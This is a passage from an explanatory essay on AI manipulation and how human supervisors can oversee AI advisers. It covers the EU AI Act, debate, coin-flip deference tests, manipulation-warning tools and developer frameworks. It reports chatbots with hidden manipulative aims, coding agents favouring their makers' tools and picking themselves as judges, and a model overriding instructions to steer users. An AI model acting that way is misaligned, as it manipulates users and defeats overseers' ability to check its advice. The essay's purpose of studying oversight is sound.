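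The bans have applied since February 2025. The rules on penalties took effect that August, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities, which do most of the enforcement, had held these powers for little more than a year by late 2026, so the terms of Article 5 had nothing like the long line of cases that defines undue influence.

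Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised several of those terms in the draft law. On a narrow reading, "subliminal" would exclude a magician's row of cards, because people can see the cards. Franklin and colleagues preferred a definition that also covers cases where people are unlikely to notice how an influence works or what it does to their decisions. The final Act's introductory text goes some way towards this by mentioning techniques that people are aware of but can't resist.

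The word "purposefully" raises the question of whose purpose counts. Franklin and colleagues suggest applying Carroll and colleagues' tests of incentive, intent and covertness. Defenders of the Act can reply that a harmful effect is enough, even if nobody intended the harm, but an authority must still show that the technique was subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative.

Another objection is that the ban covers distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. The recommender system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist could change what he wanted long before he did anything harmful. Franklin and colleagues would therefore also ban the manipulation of preferences. That would close a gap, but authorities would then have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary changes of taste without a harmful decision as evidence.

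The draft also protected people from exploitation of their known or predicted personality traits. Franklin and colleagues wanted to extend this protection to other psychological traits, such as suggestibility, but the final text removed it. The retired client might fall under Article 5(1)(b) because of her age, but her habit of reading the first page closely would not qualify her.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is more concerned about harm that builds up slowly. A therapy chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but doubts that it will prevent harm of this kind. Telling users they are talking to an AI system may not help either, because people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. An authority could add up the effects of many conversations,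 but it would still have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life.

### Presumption or prohibition

Article 5 is hard to apply to one person's decision if the influence leaves no trace. The retired client can't show which technique worked on her or what she would have done without it. Under the English rule she would not have to show either, provided the transaction called for an explanation. The adviser, who knows how he chose the pages, would have to give that explanation.

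This advantage could carry over to AI systems. A company that runs a financial chatbot can keep the chatbot's instructions and records of its conversations, while the customer may remember only a helpful chat. But the English doctrine concerns trust between parties to a relationship, so a customer would probably have to show that her trust in the chatbot gave the company influence over her. She would also have to suspect something and be willing to sue. Even if she won, the court would undo only her contract, and the company could keep steering its other customers.

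A regulator has a different advantage because it can compare groups. If a randomised test showed that a chatbot raised annuity sales as much as the adviser's best folder did, the regulator would know that the chatbot had changed many people's decisions, without having to identify those people. The test would work even if every purchase looked ordinary, the case in which the presumption is weakest. It would not prove that the chatbot had used a banned technique or that anyone had suffered significant harm, so a company could steer many people into slightly worse deals without clearly breaking Article 5.

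The presumption therefore works better for a single suspicious transaction, and a regulator's tests work better for a system that steers many people towards ordinary-looking choices. Lawmakers could combine them by requiring an operator to justify the effect if tests showed that a system people rely on for advice was moving them towards whatever paid the operator most. An honest company might be able to show that the option it favoured was better for its customers. It should have to support this with evidence that others can check, because a signed assurance could be as empty as the certificate in Mrs Etridge's case.

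## How people can oversee AI systems that influence them

Suppose the adviser's firm replaces him with an AI system and appoints a supervisor, Helen, to approve each recommendation before a client sees it. The system summarises the client's file, compares the products and argues for one. The firm relies on Helen's judgement to check the system, but the system can influence that judgement because nearly everything she knows about a case comes from it.

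Many organisations also have experts hand work to AI agents. In the farming trial, analysts mostly adopted the views that a coin flip had given their agent. This gives reason to doubt the usual assumption, noted in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that such experts still make the decisions that matter.

### Why approval is weak evidence

The firm can learn from Helen's approval only if she approves good recommendations more often than bad ones. A convincing explanation can shrink that difference. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system, including wrong answers with explanations designed to keep their trust. People trusted the wrong answers almost as much as right answers with ordinary explanations. They were most vulnerable on harder tasks, in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business,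 and when the explanation sounded like an expert's. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than the facts or their view of the system.

Younger and less formally educated participants were more susceptible, so a trained supervisor might do better, though expertise doesn't always help. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups about equally. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

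The firm can't rely on Helen's confidence either. According to KIberblick, the analysts who always followed the coding agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else. Satisfaction is also unreliable. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's marketplace, people with the weaker agent rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average and people with the stronger one at 4.05, despite the difference in prices.

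Helen may also have too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Having the system ask for approval at every step doesn't solve this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Anthropic's coding tool can instead ask users to approve a whole plan. This directs their attention to the most important decisions, but the AI system also writes the plan.

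Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, say real oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Helen can reject a recommendation, so she has the power and the authority, but she has only the information the system chose for her.

### Writing down a view first

Helen could study the client's file and write down which product she would choose before she opens the recommendation. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from the first proposal and adjust it too little. It would also give her a view to defend.

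Analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed, though, so having a view did not protect them much. They might find it harder to abandon a view they had written down than one they had mentioned in conversation, but the trial did not test this.

The record is useful even if Helen keeps changing her mind. Suppose she writes down her choice in 100 cases, the system recommends a different one in 40, and she switches in 24. The firm then knows which 24 decisions the system probably changed, and a colleague can review those instead of all 100. The colleague will miss cases in which Helen and the system made the same mistake. And if Helen read only the system's summary of the file, what it left out may already have affected her first choice.

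### Asking for the best case on both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Hearing both sides counters the selective use of evidence, but it can leave some evidence out. In the earlier example, a listener had to judge whether A or B was true from 20 facts of equal strength. Suppose eight of them favour A and 12 favour B. If the system shows her five facts for each side, they cancel out and leave her belief in A at 50%. Seeing all 20 would have lowered it to about 16%. She therefore needs to know how much evidence each side has, as well as the strongest evidence for it.

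The farming trial did not test this remedy either, and it has a weakness when one system writes both cases. A system that leans towards the annuity can write a slightly duller case for the fund without saying anything false. It also chooses which options to compare, so Helen may never hear about a product it left out.

### Measuring deference with a coin flip

The farming trial also provides a method for finding out how much an overseer defers. The firm could pick cases in which products A and B suit the client about equally well, and let a coin flip decide which one the system argues for. Then:

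deference = P(Helen approves A when the system favours A) − P(Helen approves A when the system favours B)

A score of 0 means the system's preference makes no difference to Helen's choices, and a score of 100 means it determines them. The analysts' score was 72. Studies of overreliance usually count how often people accept a wrong recommendation, which requires knowing the right answer. This method doesn't require that, so it suits judgement calls. It also doesn't depend on Helen's explanation of her choices.

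Measuring her deference takes a fair number of cases. If the decisions are independent, 100 of them give an estimate accurate to within about 20 percentage points, and 400 to within about 10.

A high score shows the firm that Helen's signature adds little to the system's recommendation in such cases, though she may be right to follow an adviser that knows more than she does. As KIberblick points out, organisations treat a signature as evidence of independent judgement, and they may need to decide which decisions require that judgement and set aside time for it.

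Because both products are acceptable, the method can't show whether Helen would stop a bad recommendation. To test that, the firm could insert recommendations it knows are bad, count how many she rejects, and withdraw any she approves before clients see them. Either test steers Helen without her noticing, so she should agree to such tests beforehand, even if she doesn't know which cases they will involve.

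### A second adviser

Courts value independent advice because it comes from someone the stronger party did not choose. The same reasoning suggests that Helen should consult a second AI system. A simple calculation earlier showed that a second adviser can make a person more accurate and harder to steer, but that result depends on the advisers being independent and about equally good.

A second copy of the same system would not be independent, because it would tend to make the same choices. According to IT之家, the farming trial's researchers warned that widely shared defaults could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

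Helen should also avoid letting the system pick its own reviewer. *The Quiet Bundling*, by freesystems, describes experiments in which two coding agents, Claude and Codex, heavily favoured the software tools of the companies that made them. Codex mostly switched when told that the rival's tools were better, but Claude mostly did not. Agents designing an evaluation also tended to choose their own model as the judge.

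A weaker second adviser may make Helen feel safer than she is. Of the 28 people in Anthropic's marketplace who used both the stronger and the weaker agent in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one. Helen might likewise not notice that her second adviser was losing the argument.

### Debate between AI systems

Helen could have the two systems argue against each other instead of asking each for advice separately. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

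The judge doesn't have to understand the whole question, because the debaters can narrow it down. Helen, for example, can't compare four products over thirty years. One system says that the annuity is the cheapest, and its opponent replies that this ignores a charge for early withdrawal. The first denies that there is such a charge, and the opponent cites a clause on page 40 of the contract, which Helen can read herself.

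The proposal includes a mathematical argument that this could work even with a wide capability gap. A judge who can make only quick checks, and who hears from one adviser, can settle problems whose answers have a short proof. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation would take. Computer scientists believe this class of problems is far larger. However, real debaters are not perfect, and the argument assumes that the judge makes no mistake in the final check.

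Some experiments support the idea that debate between AI systems can help people find the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that their quotations were genuine.

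Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found more mixed results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The weaker models, acting as judges, were more accurate after a debate between stronger models than after hearing one stronger model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. When the judges already had all the information, the results varied by task.

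The evidence for debate is therefore strongest where the debaters know more than the judge and the judge can verify what they cite. Many of Helen's cases depend on interpretation, such as whether three good years show that a fund manager is skilled. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, rival persuaders can then keep her from learning anything from the data. If the choice depends on how much the client values security, there may also be no right answer for a debate to reveal.

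### Allowing only accurate claims

In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues tested a rule that told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI model with web access then checked its claims.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory, in points | 11.9 | 4.6 |
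| Fall in belief when arguing against the theory, in points | 12.9 | 11.0 |

The rule cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about three fifths and hardly affected its power to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory but did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it was about 64% as effective as it had been without the rule.

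The remaining persuasion relied mostly on selection. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Since about 90% of the theories were false, people were usually worse informed after hearing mostly accurate claims. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find little wrong.

The rule is still worth having because an overseer can check whether a statement is true more easily than whether a selection of statements is fair. Listeners seem unable to judge either during a conversation. They rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one.

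Developers can also build something like the rule into a model. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. That result is good for the public, but the model overrode its instructions in order to move people toward the view it treated as right, and an overseer would want to know when else it might do that.

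### Tools that warn about manipulation

Warnings about specific tactics can be very effective if they are accurate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky investments. Half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled manipulative replies from then on. Users could open a label to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might work on them and what aim it served.

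On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. DISARM had a larger effect than most of the disclosures in earlier experiments, probably because it told people the chatbot's aim during the conversation.

The warnings were accurate because the chatbot planned each reply before writing it, and DISARM read the plan. A supervisor like Helen may have only the text of the conversation. When the researchers tried to identify manipulative tactics from the text, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

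Even a much better classifier would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a tool catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 conversations, only nine of which (15%) are manipulative. Users who learned that most warnings were wrong might start to ignore them. The DISARM experiment can't show how people would treat false alarms, because everyone in it talked to the manipulative chatbot.

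Counting manipulative tactics may be the wrong approach. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and measured their beliefs before and after. They then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of manipulative cues is a poor predictor of their success.

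A tool could try to predict the change in belief directly. The language models that Shen and colleagues tested did this moderately well. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Such a tool could help a regulator decide which systems to examine, but it is too inaccurate to show Helen whether a particular conversation has influenced her. A steerer could also use an accurate tool to choose what to send.

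### What developers and regulators require

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out capabilities at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to these capabilities, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues extend the tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

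The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among four categories of severe risk to measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. One argument for this approach is that the harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model and how. But a company that stops measuring a capability before release may not notice when it grows.

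The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and Article 5 of the Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Manipulation defined this way is hard to test for before a model is released, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to see whether a model can, so they have to use small stakes and extrapolate. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model attempts manipulation, which they consider a harm in itself. They also say that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. A system that moved each of Helen's clients into a slightly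 worse product could cause this kind of harm.

Developers also give their models rules of conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. The January 2026 version adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

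### Testing the disclosure rule

The disclosure test works well for the original adviser. He would not want to tell his client that he had put the newspaper feature first because fear would help him earn his commission. The test also works when a company tells a chatbot to secretly promote certain products.

Some influence passes the test because the influencer is willing to disclose it, even though it seems objectionable. Adams hid nothing when he drank in front of a recovering alcoholic to win a promotion. Researchers ticked boxes on advance directives and told people they had done so, but the ticks still influenced people. So being willing to disclose an influence doesn't show that the target can resist it.

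A system also can't disclose a preference it doesn't know it has. The coding agent favoured the same options in most runs without being told to, and might sincerely have described its advice as neutral. A system's values also shape what it is comfortable disclosing. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback almost always justified their harmful advice as good for the user, so they might have passed the test by their own standards.

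The test can also be too strict if it requires disclosure at the time of the influence. A teacher may hide the answer to a puzzle so that a pupil works it out, and would spoil the lesson if she explained her method during it. She would happily explain it to the pupil afterwards or to the parents beforehand, so the test should allow disclosure at another time or to someone who represents the person.

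A firm could make the rule less dependent on the system's comfort by disclosing the influence to a random half of users and comparing the results. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, its effect on their opinions fell by about half. A large drop is a reason to investigate, while a small one proves less, as the ticked boxes show. Even a large drop may partly reflect people rejecting good advice because of the disclosure.

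### What still works as the gap widens

Several of these checks require Helen to judge arguments. Writing down her own view first and reading the best case for each side will help her less if the system understands both the products and her much better than she does. Debate is easier for her because she has to settle only narrow disputes, but she must still settle them correctly.

Checking a sample of cases thoroughly solves the problem of volume but not the problem of ability. Suppose that 10% of the system's recommendations are bad and that Helen examines 60 chosen at random. If she recognises every bad recommendation she sees, she will almost certainly find at least one:

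1 − 0.90⁶⁰ = 99.8%

The chance falls to about 70% if she recognises only one in five of them, and to about 6% if she recognises one in a hundred. Adding more supervisors like her would help little if they all missed the same things.

Other checks work even if Helen can't understand the arguments. The coin-flip test works however persuasive the system is, because the firm only has to compare what she approved under each condition. A regulator can also compare what happens to clients of different systems. But someone has to decide what to measure, and the farming trial showed that an AI agent can strongly influence such decisions. So the firm should choose its measures before it consults the system, and have people who don't work with the system make the comparison.

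Comparing outcomes works best when they come soon and are easy to count. A hospital can find out within weeks whether an AI system's advice reduces infections. Helen's firm may need decades to learn whether its clients bought the right annuities, and by then the system will have advised thousands more. For decisions like these, the firm can limit the damage with rules set in advance, which don't depend on Helen winning an argument with the system. One such rule is the cap on how much of their savings clients put into any one product. The firm could also give clients several months to cancel, and it could pay the same commission whichever product they choose.
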